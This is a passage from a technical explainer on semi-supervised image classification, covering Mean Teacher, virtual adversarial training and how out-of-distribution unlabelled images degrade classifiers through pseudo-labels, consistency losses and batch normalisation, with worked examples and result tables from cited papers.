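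Extra unlabelled digits reduced Mean Teacher's error considerably. With 500 SVHN labels and about 573,000 images in all, its error fell to 2.46%, matching the 2.50% it reached with all 73,257 labels and no extra images. The extra images were also house numbers, so the unlabelled data stayed in-distribution.

Tarvainen and Valpola then used larger networks, which cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 12.3% to 6.3%. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used 10% of the labels and reached 9.1%, where the previous best was 35.2%. The 9.1% is evidently top-5 error, since the best result they list using all the labels is 3.8%. Top-5 error counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the model's five most probable.

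The ImageNet comparison overstates the benefit of Mean Teacher, because the earlier record came from a different network and the new network has no labelled-only baseline. *Dual Student* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides such a baseline for a smaller, 50-layer network. Mean Teacher lowered that network's top-5 error from 19.8% to 16.7% and its top-1 error, which counts how often the most probable class is wrong, from 42.2% to 37.8%. Mean Teacher did help, but much of the drop from 35.2% to 9.1% in the original comparison probably came from the change of network.

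### What the ablations found

Tarvainen and Valpola also varied one or a few parts of the method at a time, on SVHN with 250 labels. The method needed some source of randomness, either random shifts of the images or dropout, to work passably. Dropout in the teacher added little if the student already had it. The decay and the consistency weight each had a range of good values spanning roughly a factor of ten, and performance fell quickly outside it.

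In another test, the network had two output layers, one trained on the labels and the other trained to agree with the teacher, with a penalty for differences between their outputs. Letting the outputs differ moderately removed the need to raise the consistency weight slowly, but letting them differ too much hurt accuracy.

Squared error also worked better than KL divergence as the consistency loss. Tarvainen and Valpola suggest that the teacher is overconfident and that squared error gives less weight to its confidence, though they didn't test this explanation. The result may not hold on other data, as they used KL divergence on ImageNet.

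In the training curves, the averaged weights gave more accurate predictions than the student's own weights after an initial period. Part of the gain came from using the average to produce the targets. When Tarvainen and Valpola computed the average but did not use it for the targets, learning was slower and overfitting began earlier.

### Why averaging helps

Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018), in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, offer an explanation for why averaging helps. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels for 180 epochs and found that those with a consistency loss were still taking large steps at the end. Between epochs 170 and 180, the Mean Teacher student changed its predicted class on 6.1% of the test images, compared with 3.9% for a labelled-only network. The student was moving among many solutions that were about equally accurate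 but made different mistakes. Averaging their weights gives a point between them that can be more accurate than any of them.

If that is right, averaging over a longer stretch of training should help more, and it did. Athiwaratkun and colleagues cycled the learning rate up and down so that the student's weights kept changing, and averaged those weights over many epochs. With 4,000 labels, this lowered the best published CIFAR-10 error from 6.3% to 5.0%.

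### The teacher repeats the student's mistakes

Averaging the student's weights can cancel errors that appear at only some training steps. But if the student classifies a particular dog as a cat at nearly every step, the teacher will most likely do the same, and its prediction then becomes the student's target. This is a form of confirmation bias, which also affects pseudo-labelling. Ke and colleagues argue that it can make a misclassification irreversible.

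They also prove that if the student's weights converge, the teacher's weights, which are an exponential moving average of the student's, converge to the same limit. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the distance between teacher and student approached zero as training went on, while two independently trained networks stayed well apart. Athiwaratkun and colleagues' results limit how far the proof applies, since a student that is still taking large steps has not converged. But even a teacher some distance from the student's current weights can share the student's persistent errors.

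Ke and colleagues' alternative, Dual Student, trains two students from different starting points. One student can teach the other about an image only if its prediction is stable, meaning that the student gives the same class to two versions of the image and is confident about at least one. If both students' predictions are stable, the student whose predictions vary less teaches the other.

With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 15.7% for Dual Student and 18.8% for Mean Teacher. With 250 SVHN labels, the errors were nearly equal, at 4.2% and 4.4%. Mean Teacher with Athiwaratkun and colleagues' longer averaging reached 15.6% on CIFAR-10, but needed four times as many epochs. Coupling therefore does limit Mean Teacher, but the error can be reduced without adding a second independent network.

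The problem persists in medical image segmentation, where a model labels every point of a scan and annotation takes a specialist's time. *Embracing Intra-Class Heterogeneity for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) traces the field's consistency methods from the Pi-model through temporal ensembling to Mean Teacher. In *Human-Inspired Asymmetric Collaboration for Dual-Student Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation*, Ren, Fang and colleagues (2026) say the EMA teacher is widely used there, but warn that it can accumulate a single student's errors and return them as targets. Their method keeps an EMA teacher and adds a second student. One student receives weakly altered scans and the other strongly altered ones, and the teacher averages only the first student's weights.

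UA-MT is a variant of Mean Teacher that allows for uncertainty in the teacher's predictions. In a comparison on scans of the heart's left atrium, with 5% of the scans labelled, it raised the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, from 62.4 to 82.3 out of 100.

### Agreement, not confidence

*Don't Fear the Unlabelled* (Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei, 2022) separates methods that encourage confident predictions, such as pseudo-labelling, from methods that encourage stable ones, such as Mean Teacher. If the teacher and the student both give a doubtful photograph probabilities of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.35 and 0.25 for the other two classes, the consistency loss is zero and the student learns nothing from it. Pseudo-labelling without a threshold would push the same prediction towards "cat". Mean Teacher can even lower the student's confidence, moving it from 0.90 towards 0.60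 if the teacher predicts 0.60.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues work out what the loss penalises in a simplified Pi-model. The teacher sees the clean image x, and the student sees it with a small amount of random noise εz. Then

average of ‖f(x + εz) − f(x)‖² ≈ ε² × ‖J(x)‖²

where f(x) is the prediction and ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of every class probability with respect to every pixel. The loss is small wherever the predictions are flat around the training images, at any level of confidence.

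The consistency loss doesn't directly reward confidence, but it may still raise it, because softmax is flattest where its outputs are near 0 and 1. With two classes, noise that increases the gap between the logits from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Noise that increases the gap from 5 to 6 moves it only from 0.993 to 0.998. A student can thus reduce the loss by making its logits larger.

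The basic loss also doesn't filter out any unlabelled examples. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Semi-Supervised Learning Framework for Object Detection*, write the unlabelled losses of many methods in one form, with a weight for each example. A confidence threshold sets some of these weights to 0, but Mean Teacher gives every example a weight of 1, apart from a gradual increase during training that applies to all of them. A photograph of a ship in the animal pool counts as much as a photograph of a cat. The student is trained to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to cat, dog and horse for the ship, however arbitrary they are.

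This need not do harm. When Laine and Aila added 500,000 images, most of which belonged to none of the 100 target classes, the error of temporal ensembling on CIFAR-100 fell from 26.3% to 23.6%. Adding 237,000 images from the target classes instead gave an error of 23.8%, even though that set happened to include about a third of CIFAR-100's own training and test images. But the result is weak evidence about Mean Teacher with few labels, because the network had all 50,000 CIFAR-100 labels in both cases, or 500 per class, and Laine and Aila had also raised the consistency weight tenfold.

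## How does virtual adversarial training choose its perturbations?

For each image, virtual adversarial training (VAT) estimates which small change to the pixels would shift the model's prediction the most, and trains the model to make the same prediction with and without that change. Mean Teacher instead compares predictions on two randomly altered versions of an image. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed VAT, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) tested it on larger image networks and added an entropy term.

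### What "virtual" means

VAT grew out of adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues developed for labelled data. A network that has learned to ignore random noise can still misclassify an image after a very small change in one particular direction, often too small for people to notice. Adversarial training finds the small change that most lowers the probability of the correct label and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly.

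An unlabelled image has no known label to attack. Miyato and colleagues use the model's current prediction in its place, which is why they call the method "virtual". For an image x, the loss is

VAT loss = largest KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

where p(x) is the model's prediction and r is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. The length ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the developer chooses its limit, ε. If the worst change within the limit moves the cat photograph's prediction from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), as the crop did earlier, the loss is again 0.060. Training treats the original prediction as a fixed target and pulls the prediction on the altered photograph towards it.

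With a fixed target, KL divergence and cross-entropy have the same gradient. Schmutz and colleagues use this to rewrite the VAT loss as an average over labels drawn from the model's prediction. On average, the update is the same as if someone had labelled the altered photograph "cat" 66.5% of the time, "dog" 24.5% and "horse" 9%.

Miyato and colleagues defend the substitution by noting that the model's prediction should be close to the true probabilities when there are many labelled examples, but semi-supervised learning is most useful when there are few. The prediction may then be wrong, and VAT spreads the error to slightly altered versions of the same image. This leaves VAT open to confirmation bias, as pseudo-labelling and Mean Teacher are.

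### One training step

Finding the exact worst change would require a separate search for every image at every update. Miyato and colleagues use an approximation that takes one extra gradient:

1. Compute the prediction p(x) and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random direction d with length 1.
3. Move the image a tiny distance ξ along d. Compute the KL divergence from p(x) to the prediction at x + ξd, and the gradient g of that divergence with respect to the change in the image.
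4. Divide g by its own length and multiply by ε. The result is the perturbation r.
5. Compute the KL divergence from p(x) to the prediction at x + r. Average it over the batch, add it to the labelled loss and update the network's weights.

The probe distance ξ is 10⁻⁶ in the experiments, far smaller than ε, which is typically around 1 or more. The algorithm listing in the 2017 paper leaves out the multiplication by ε in step 4, but the paper's equation for r includes it.

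The update in step 5 treats r as a constant, although r depends on the weights. Miyato and colleagues tried to account for that dependence in their 2015 experiments but found its gradient too volatile to be useful. Training with VAT takes at most about three times as much computation as training without it.

The same procedure also works on a network's internal features. *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025) describes a teacher–student system that does this. It computes one perturbation from the teacher and one from the student, then chooses between them based on how much each changes the predictions. The student's perturbation is often better early in training.

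### Why the method needs a probe

Virtual adversarial training needs the random probe because the gradient at the original image is always zero. The KL divergence between the two predictions is never negative, and it is zero when r = 0 because the predictions are then identical. The original image is therefore a minimum of the divergence, where the slope is zero in every direction.

The valley is steeper on some sides than others, and its curvature shows which. For a small r,

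KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at r = 0. Its eigenvectors are directions that H stretches or shrinks without turning, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along its eigenvector. The worst small change points along the leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

Computing that eigenvector directly is too slow for images, because the work grows with the cube of the number of pixel values. VAT instead uses power iteration, which multiplies a random direction by H, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Suppose H has eigenvalues of 10 and 1, and the random direction has equal components along both eigenvectors. After one multiplication, the component along the leading eigenvector is ten times as large as the other, and after two, it is a hundred times as large.

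Since the gradient at r = 0 is zero, the gradient at ξd is approximately ξHd, which has the same direction as Hd. Steps 3 and 4 therefore carry out one round of power iteration without constructing H.

### Why one round is usually enough

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues measured test errors of 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They infer that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second largest, but warn that this may not hold for other data or models.

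The structure of H also helps. As *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) points out, H is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the input:

H = Σₖ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ

where gₖ is the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the image. Each class contributes one direction, so H has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are classes, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, note. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values but only ten classes. A single multiplication by H removes every part of the random direction that has no effect on the prediction to this order, which is nearly all of it. Further rounds only choose among the few directions that remain.

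The small number of classes also allows an exact solution. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) computes the leading eigenvector from a matrix with one row and one column per class. This requires a gradient for every class, whereas VAT's probe requires only one.

### A worked example

Take a two-class logistic model with two inputs and the weight vector w = (3, 4). Its logit is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the logistic function turns this into p, the probability of class A. Miyato and colleagues give the approximate VAT penalty for such a model:

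penalty ≈ ½ p(1 − p) ε²‖w‖²

The length of w is 5. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is ½ × 0.09 × 0.01 × 25, or about 0.011, at a point where p is 0.9. It rises to about 0.031 on the decision boundary, where p is 0.5, and falls to about 0.001 where p is 0.99.

Power iteration needs only one round here. Suppose the random direction is (1, 0). H is p(1 − p) times wwᵀ, so multiplying H by this direction gives a multiple of (9, 12), which rescales to the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). This is the direction of w, and scaling it to length 0.1 gives the perturbation (0.06, 0.08).

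The opposite perturbation, (−0.06, −0.08), has the same approximate penalty but a different exact one. At the point where p is 0.9, moving towards the boundary lowers p to 0.85 and gives a KL divergence of 0.0129, while moving away raises p to 0.94 and gives 0.0099. The sign VAT finds depends on the random starting direction, so about half the time it uses the weaker perturbation. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, compute the divergence for both signs and keep the sign that gives the larger value. They report that this improves the method, and they prove that in a two-class logistic model the true worst direction always points towards the boundary.

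Points near the boundary have the largest penalties, so the total penalty is higher when the boundary runs through a crowded region. Miyato and colleagues show the effect on a two-dimensional dataset with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones. After ten updates, the boundary still ran through the data and the loss was high along it. As training continued, the boundary moved away and the model came to give points in the same cluster the same label.

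Kim and colleagues give this a theoretical basis. They consider classifiers whose predicted class changes as rarely as possible under small perturbations. Under a form of the cluster assumption, the one that best fits the labels agrees with the best possible classifier on nearly all inputs, and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. The proof concerns an idealised loss that counts class changes in every direction. VAT replaces that count with a divergence and checks only one direction, so the result supports VAT but doesn't guarantee that it will perform as well.

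### Random noise and true labels

If r points in a random direction instead of the worst one, the average penalty in the two-input example is half as large. With d inputs it is 1/d as large, because very few random directions are close to the worst one. For a two-class logistic model on CIFAR-10 images, random noise of the same length would have 1/3,072 of the effect. Miyato and colleagues tried larger noise, with lengths of up to 50 on MNIST, compared with 5 for VAT. But larger noise still penalises sensitivity in all directions together, while VAT concentrates on the direction where the model is most sensitive.

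Random noise also makes the gradient vary more between updates than VAT does, up to three times as much on MNIST. To see whether this explained the higher error of random noise, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each update and tuned the weight on the loss. Early in training, the gradients were then about as steady as VAT's, but random noise still did worse, so the choice of direction matters apart from its effect on gradient variance.

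Adversarial training with true labels doesn't need a probe, because the loss on a true label generally has a non-zero slope at the original image. The label also determines the sign of the perturbation. In the example with p = 0.9, if the point belongs to class A, the adversarial change lowers p to 0.85. If it belongs to the other class, the change raises p to 0.94, and training pushes p down towards the correct answer. VAT doesn't use the label, so it computes the same penalty in both cases, even though the second prediction is wrong.

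Even so, VAT did slightly better than adversarial training on MNIST when all 60,000 labels were available. The test error was 0.64% with VAT, 0.71% with adversarial training, 0.84% with random noise and 1.11% with none of the three. The 2015 paper also compares the methods on two artificial datasets, one of crescents and one of circles, with 16 labelled points each. VAT and adversarial training found the intended boundary on both, while random noise found it only on the crescents.

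### The original results

The 2017 paper reports these test errors, in per cent, for semi-supervised learning:

| Data and labels | Network | Random noise | VAT | VAT with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | fully connected | 6.81 | 1.36 | – |
| MNIST, 1,000 | fully connected | 1.58 | 1.27 | – |
| SVHN, 1,000 | small | 8.41 | 6.83 | – |
| SVHN, 1,000 | large | – | 5.77 | 4.28 |
| SVHN, 1,000, with shifts | large | – | 5.42 | 3.86 |
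| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | small | 18.56 | 14.87 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | large | – | 14.18 | 13.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000, with shifts and flips | large | – | 11.36 | 10.55 |

VAT's advantage over random noise is largest on MNIST with 100 labels. Adding shifts and flips improves results further, which suggests that VAT and ordinary image alterations help in different ways and are useful to combine. With these alterations and similar networks, plain VAT had a lower error than Mean Teacher on CIFAR-10 but a higher error on SVHN.

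The table has no labelled-only baseline, but the 2015 paper includes one for simpler networks. There, VAT reduced the error from 22.0% to 2.3% on MNIST with 100 labels, from 43.2% to 24.6% on SVHN with 1,000 labels, and from 20.0% to 9.9% on NORB, a collection of photographs of toy objects. In both papers, the MNIST experiments used another 1,000 labelled images to choose ε, ten times the number of labels in the smallest training set.

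Oliver and colleagues also varied the number of SVHN labels. VAT's error changed little as labels became scarcer, while the Pi-model's rose steadily. They warn that this pattern may not hold for other networks and settings.

### How large should ε be?

For a small ε, the VAT loss is approximately

½ λ ε² × (average largest eigenvalue of H)

where λ is the weight on the unlabelled loss. Doubling ε therefore has about the same effect as quadrupling λ, and there is little point in tuning both. Miyato and colleagues fixed λ at 1 in their benchmark tests and tuned only ε. At larger values the approximation breaks down and the two settings have different effects.

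The right perturbation size, ε, depends on the data and on how the developer scales the pixel values. Oliver and colleagues needed an ε of 6 for CIFAR-10 but only 1 for SVHN, probably because they normalised the two datasets differently. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, these perturbations change each value by about 0.11 and 0.02. The number of labels may matter too. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues searched for ε on MNIST between 0.2 and 0.4 with 100 labels, and between 1.5 and 2.5 with 600 or more.

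VAT has little effect if ε is too small. If ε is too large, the altered image may no longer show its original class, and the model learns to give constant predictions over images that would never occur. The best setting can be close to that point. Miyato and colleagues describe the images altered at the ε that worked best on CIFAR-10 as "on the verge of total corruption". VAT's perturbations are usually described as tiny, which fits the derivation better than the best-performing settings.

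### Why add an entropy term?

Like Mean Teacher's loss, the VAT loss is low when predictions are stable, even if they are not confident. In the logistic example, at the point where p is 0.9, doubling both weights leaves the boundary in place, raises p to 0.988 and reduces the penalty from 0.011 to 0.006. Halving the weights instead lowers p to 0.75 and also reduces the penalty to 0.006. The model can therefore reduce the loss by becoming either more or less confident.

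Entropy minimisation, which penalises uncertain predictions, distinguishes between the two solutions. The entropy is 0.07 when p is 0.988 and 0.56 when p is 0.75, so the combined loss is lower for the confident solution. VAT penalises the wiggly boundaries that entropy minimisation alone can produce, because those boundaries pass close to many points.

In the 2017 results, the entropy term lowered the error by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. Oliver and colleagues found smaller reductions of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on SVHN. They gave the entropy term a weight of 0.06, while Miyato and colleagues gave it the same weight as the VAT loss.

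Papers often label the combination of VAT and entropy minimisation "VAT + EntMin". Its loss directly favours confident predictions and plain VAT's does not, so a finding about the confidence or calibration of one may not hold for the other.

### Every unlabelled example counts

Standard VAT applies its loss to every unlabelled example, and Sohn and colleagues give each one a weight of 1, as in Mean Teacher. Miyato and colleagues also include the labelled images in the average.

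A photograph of a ship in the animal pool therefore gets its own worst-case perturbation, and the model learns to keep its cat, dog and horse probabilities steady when the photograph changes slightly. A confidence threshold would discard the ship if the model were unsure about it, whereas VAT tends to give it more weight, because its penalty is usually larger where the prediction is uncertain. A ship that the model places halfway between cat and dog will affect training more than a cat it recognises with confidence, provided the model is equally sensitive to changes in both images.

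## Why can out-of-distribution examples damage the classifier?

Most obviously, a photograph of a car can harm an animal classifier by receiving a false pseudo-label, but only some methods use pseudo-labels. The photograph can also move the decision boundary through a consistency loss, distort the network's batch normalisation, or take the place of a useful photograph in the batch.

### A car that becomes a horse

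Suppose the network gives a car photograph probabilities of 0.25 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.45 for horse. Softmax has no "none of these", so under Lee's original method, which has no threshold, the pseudo-label is horse. Adjusting the logits directly with a step size of 0.5, as in the earlier example, changes the probabilities as follows:

| Updates | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
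| 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

After about 28 updates the confidence passes 0.95.

With a threshold of 0.95, the network would have ignored this car at the start. But training on other photographs changes its predictions for the car. If the car stands in front of a fence, as many of the horses do, its predicted probability of being a horse may rise past the threshold even though it has never had a pseudo-label. Chen and colleagues note in *C-Score* that a confident OOD image then enters training in the same way as an ID one.

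The false label affects other photographs through the shared weights. In the last layer, the logit for class i is wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h is the list of features that the earlier layers compute and bᵢ is a constant for the class. One gradient step of size η on the car changes the logits of another photograph, with features h′, by

Δzᵢ = −η (pᵢ − yᵢ)(h·h′ + 1)

On the first update, pᵢ − yᵢ is −0.55 for horse. A dog photograph with features similar to the car's therefore gets a higher horse logit. Even a photograph that shares no features with the car gets a slightly higher horse logit, because the update also increases the constant.

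One car image hardly affects the classifier, but thousands do if their pseudo-labels favour the same class. Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10's six animal classes and used it to pseudo-label both animals and vehicles. The most common pseudo-label was 1.5 times as frequent as the rarest for animals, and 18 times as frequent for vehicles. The imbalance depends on the classes, however. With CIFAR-10 divided into five known and five unseen classes, the ratios were 1.6 for the known classes and 2.5 for the unseen ones.

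Pseudo-labelling made the imbalance worse. When the unlabelled pool contained only vehicles, the final network put almost all vehicles into one animal class, along with many test images of the other five animals. Han and colleagues suggest that labelled data can correct wrong pseudo-labels on animals but not on vehicles, because the labelled set contains no vehicles. For example, if the network takes an unlabelled dog for a cat, training on labelled dogs can correct the mistake.

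They also tested whether the harm comes from the images or from their labels. Using a pool made up entirely of OOD images, they compared leaving these images out with three ways of labelling them. In one, they assigned each unseen class to a different known class, for example all ships to bird and all trucks to cat, and reported the best of ten random assignments. The other two put all OOD images in a single extra class or gave them their true classes. The figures are test accuracy on the known classes, in per cent:

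| Data | Images left out | Assigned to known classes | One extra class | True classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| SVHN | 88.3 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 63.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.1 | 34.9 | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 48.1 | 45.6 | 49.6 | 56.0 |

The same images lowered accuracy with one set of labels and raised it with another. Han and colleagues suggest that learning to tell aeroplanes from trucks may teach a network about wings, which also helps it tell birds from dogs. A developer with unlabelled images doesn't know their true classes, and ordinary pseudo-labelling can only assign them to known classes. Even assigning them consistently to known classes did not help, so better pseudo-labels of that kind are unlikely to solve the problem.

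This cause applies directly to pseudo-labelling, FixMatch and FixMatch's relatives. It should also affect VAT when a developer adds an entropy term, since that term favours a confident choice among the known classes for every car. Plain VAT and Mean Teacher don't require such a choice.

### Agreement around the wrong points

VAT and Mean Teacher train the classifier to make stable predictions around the car, whatever those predictions are. Whether this moves the decision boundary depends mainly on how close the car is to that boundary.

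In a simple example, a classifier has a single input x, with all the cats at −2 and all the dogs at 2. It gives "dog" a probability p equal to the logistic function of 3(x − b), so its boundary is at x = b. The approximate VAT penalty at each point is then proportional to p(1 − p). With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the sum of p(1 − p) over one cat and one dog is 0.005 for a boundary at 0 and 0.045 for a boundary at 1, so the penalty keeps the boundary in the middle.

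If we add an equal number of OOD points at 0, such as photographs of foxes, the total penalty is 0.255 with the boundary at 0 but only 0.090 with it at 1. The foxes fill the gap that VAT relies on, so the penalty is lower with the boundary halfway between the foxes and either the dogs or the cats. If the dogs are spread out a little, any that fall between 0 and 1 will be on the wrong side of a boundary at 1.

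If the OOD points are at −10 instead, they have practically no effect. The model already gives them a "dog" probability very close to zero, and small perturbations don't change it. The points still provide no useful information, but the loss around them is close to zero for any boundary between the cats and the dogs.

The same reasoning applies to Mean Teacher, at least in the simplified form with small random noise. With two classes, its penalty is proportional to p²(1 − p)², which falls even faster away from the boundary.

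An OOD point can be far from all the animals and still be close to the boundary, because the boundary extends into regions with no animals. A flexible network may be able to bend the boundary there without changing its predictions for cats and dogs, but a linear classifier would have to move the whole boundary.

This fits *USE*, in which Chen and colleagues report that VAT's perturbations sometimes helped it handle OOD examples, depending on the type of contamination.

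### How OOD examples distort batch normalisation

Batch normalisation works on activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. For each activation h, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch and rescales:

ĥ = α(h − μ)/σ + β

The network learns the scale α and the shift β. It also keeps running averages of μ and σ during training, and at test time it uses these instead of the batch's own values.

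Suppose an activation has mean 0 and variance 1 on animals, and mean 10 and variance 1 on cars. In a batch of animals alone, normalisation leaves the values −1 and 1 unchanged, apart from the effect of α and β. In a batch with equal numbers of animals and cars, the mean is 5. The variance is 26, which is the variance within each group (1) plus the squared distance between each group's mean and the overall mean (25), so the standard deviation is about 5.1. The animal values −1 and 1 then become −1.18 and −0.78, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.39.

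A much smaller share of cars also has a large effect. If the share is r and the two means are d apart, the variance is 1 + r(1 − r)d². With 10% cars, the variance is 10 and the gap between the two animal values is 0.63.

If every batch contained the same mixture, the network could learn a larger α to undo the shrinkage. But some programs pass the labelled photographs through the network in separate batches. The later layers then receive −1 for an animal in a labelled batch but −1.18 for the same animal in a mixed one, and 1 for another animal becomes −0.78. If the running averages come largely from mixed batches, all the animals at test time may get values that were rare in the labelled batches. Many networks next set negative values to zero, which would erase the difference between −1.18 and −0.78 unless β raises them first.

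If the network has batch normalisation, OOD examples can damage the classifier under any of the three methods. Examples far from the decision boundary can do the most harm this way, although they barely affect a consistency loss. A confidence threshold offers no protection, because each example passes through the network and contributes to the batch statistics before the threshold can reject it.

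A common remedy, which Oliver and colleagues also used, is to stop unlabelled batches from updating the running averages. This protects the values used at test time, but *Revisiting consistency for semi-supervised semantic segmentation* (2021) points out that training still normalises each batch by its own mean and variance. So the cars still distort the activations of animals in the same unlabelled batch.

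Batch normalisation can cause problems even without unseen classes. In standard benchmark tests, Zhang and colleagues found that Mean Teacher could become very unstable when labelled and unlabelled batches took turns updating the running averages, so their software also lets only labelled batches update them.

### Two moons with contamination

Zhao (2023), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, separates the effect of batch normalisation from the effect of points near the boundary. The study first appeared in 2020, with three co-authors. It uses the two moons dataset with six labelled points and 2,000 unlabelled ID points, a three-layer network and mainly VAT. The OOD points lie either far from the decision boundary or close to it, and the percentages below are their share of the pool. In the "frozen" version, unlabelled points don't update the running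 averages. The figures are test accuracy, in per cent:

| Network | Far, 25% | Far, 50% | Far, 75% | Close, 25% | Close, 50% | Close, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| No batch normalisation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 83.4 | 82.4 |
| Batch normalisation | 60.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 84.7 | 82.3 | 80.4 |
| Frozen batch normalisation | 89.7 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 89.7 | 87.0 | 81.0 |

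The far points reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance for two classes, when batch normalisation was used, but did no harm without it. Points close to the boundary did damage with or without it. At a ratio of 25% they removed most of the benefit of the unlabelled data, and at higher ratios the result was slightly worse than the labelled-only baseline.

The results for frozen batch normalisation are identical for far and close OOD points, including the standard deviations. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The table therefore can't show whether freezing works better for one kind of point than for the other.

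### Fashion images and blended digits

Zhao and his co-authors repeated the comparison on MNIST with ten labels per digit and LeNet, a small image network. For contaminants far from the boundary they used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. For contaminants close to it they averaged pairs of different digits, so that a blend of a 3 and a 7, for example, lies between the two classes. Half of the pool was OOD. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

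| Method | Batch normalisation | No OOD | Clothing | Blended digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | yes | 97.2 | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| VAT | no | 97.1 | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| Pi-model | yes | 95.3 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| Pi-model | no | 95.3 | 95.2 | 91.1 |

Clothing images lowered VAT's accuracy by 22 percentage points with batch normalisation and hardly at all without it. With batch normalisation, they also harmed both methods more than blended digits did. Zhao's summary that OOD examples near the boundary matter more than distant ones therefore holds only for networks without batch normalisation.

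Blended digits also did more damage with batch normalisation, lowering VAT's accuracy by 7.3 points with it and 1.7 points without it. This may be because averaging two digits reduces the variance of pixel brightness but leaves the mean roughly unchanged. If so, an OOD image can lie near the boundary and still distort the batch statistics.

Zhao later added handwritten letters as a second contaminant near the boundary. To check the groups, he measured "vacuity", the uncertainty that comes from a lack of evidence. It averaged 0.25 for clothing, 0.15 for blended digits, 0.14 for letters and 0.09 for ordinary digits. But vacuity measures unfamiliarity more than distance from the boundary. A letter may look like one particular digit rather than lie between classes, as the blended digits do by construction.

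The clearest evidence that distant OOD examples are harmless without batch normalisation comes from small experiments on the simplest data. Two moons has only two inputs, and MNIST digits are easy to separate. Zhao found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, but he could compare only the ordinary and frozen versions of batch normalisation there, because the Wide ResNet he used performs much worse without batch normalisation.

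### Is batch normalisation the root cause?

A different experiment suggests that the answer depends on the method. Zając, Żołna and Jastrzębski (2019), in *Split Batch Normalization*, kept the same ten CIFAR-10 classes in the labelled data and the pool but distorted every unlabelled image, for example by inverting its colours or rotating it by 90 degrees. They then compared ordinary batch normalisation with a version that computes separate means and variances for labelled and unlabelled images. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

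| Training | Undistorted | Inverted colours | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Teacher | 83.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Mean Teacher, separate statistics | 83.1 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| VAT | 85.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| VAT, separate statistics | 85.2 | 78.8 | 78.6 |

The labelled-only baseline was 79.4%. Sharing statistics fully explains why Mean Teacher fell below this baseline, but not why it lost its original gain. Using separate statistics made little difference for VAT.

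Zając and colleagues then tested a different network without batch normalisation, which reached 73.1% accuracy when trained only on the labelled data. Mean Teacher scored 73.2% with inverted colours and 72.8% with rotation, so the distorted images had almost no effect on it. VAT scored 69.9% and 70.0%, about three points below the baseline. They conclude that batch normalisation is not the root cause of the instability. That is convincing for VAT, but the Mean Teacher results are also consistent with batch normalisation causing most of the harm. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

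The VAT results limit how widely Zhao's finding about distant examples applies, although a rotated cat may not be far from the boundary between cats and dogs. Zając and colleagues also found that labelled and distorted images produced clearly different activations in the networks' late layers, with or without batch normalisation. So the network already processes the two groups differently, and batch normalisation then mixes their statistics.

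Later work still treats batch normalisation as a weak point. *Unsupervised Learning for Class Distribution Mismatch* (2025) tested a method that trains partly on artificially generated images. On CIFAR-10 with a 60% mismatch, the method did better when only the generated images updated α and β than when all training images did.

### Weighted batch normalisation

Zhao's repair gives each unlabelled example a weight, ideally 1 for ID examples and 0 for OOD ones. The weight multiplies the example's unlabelled loss and also determines how much it counts in batch normalisation:

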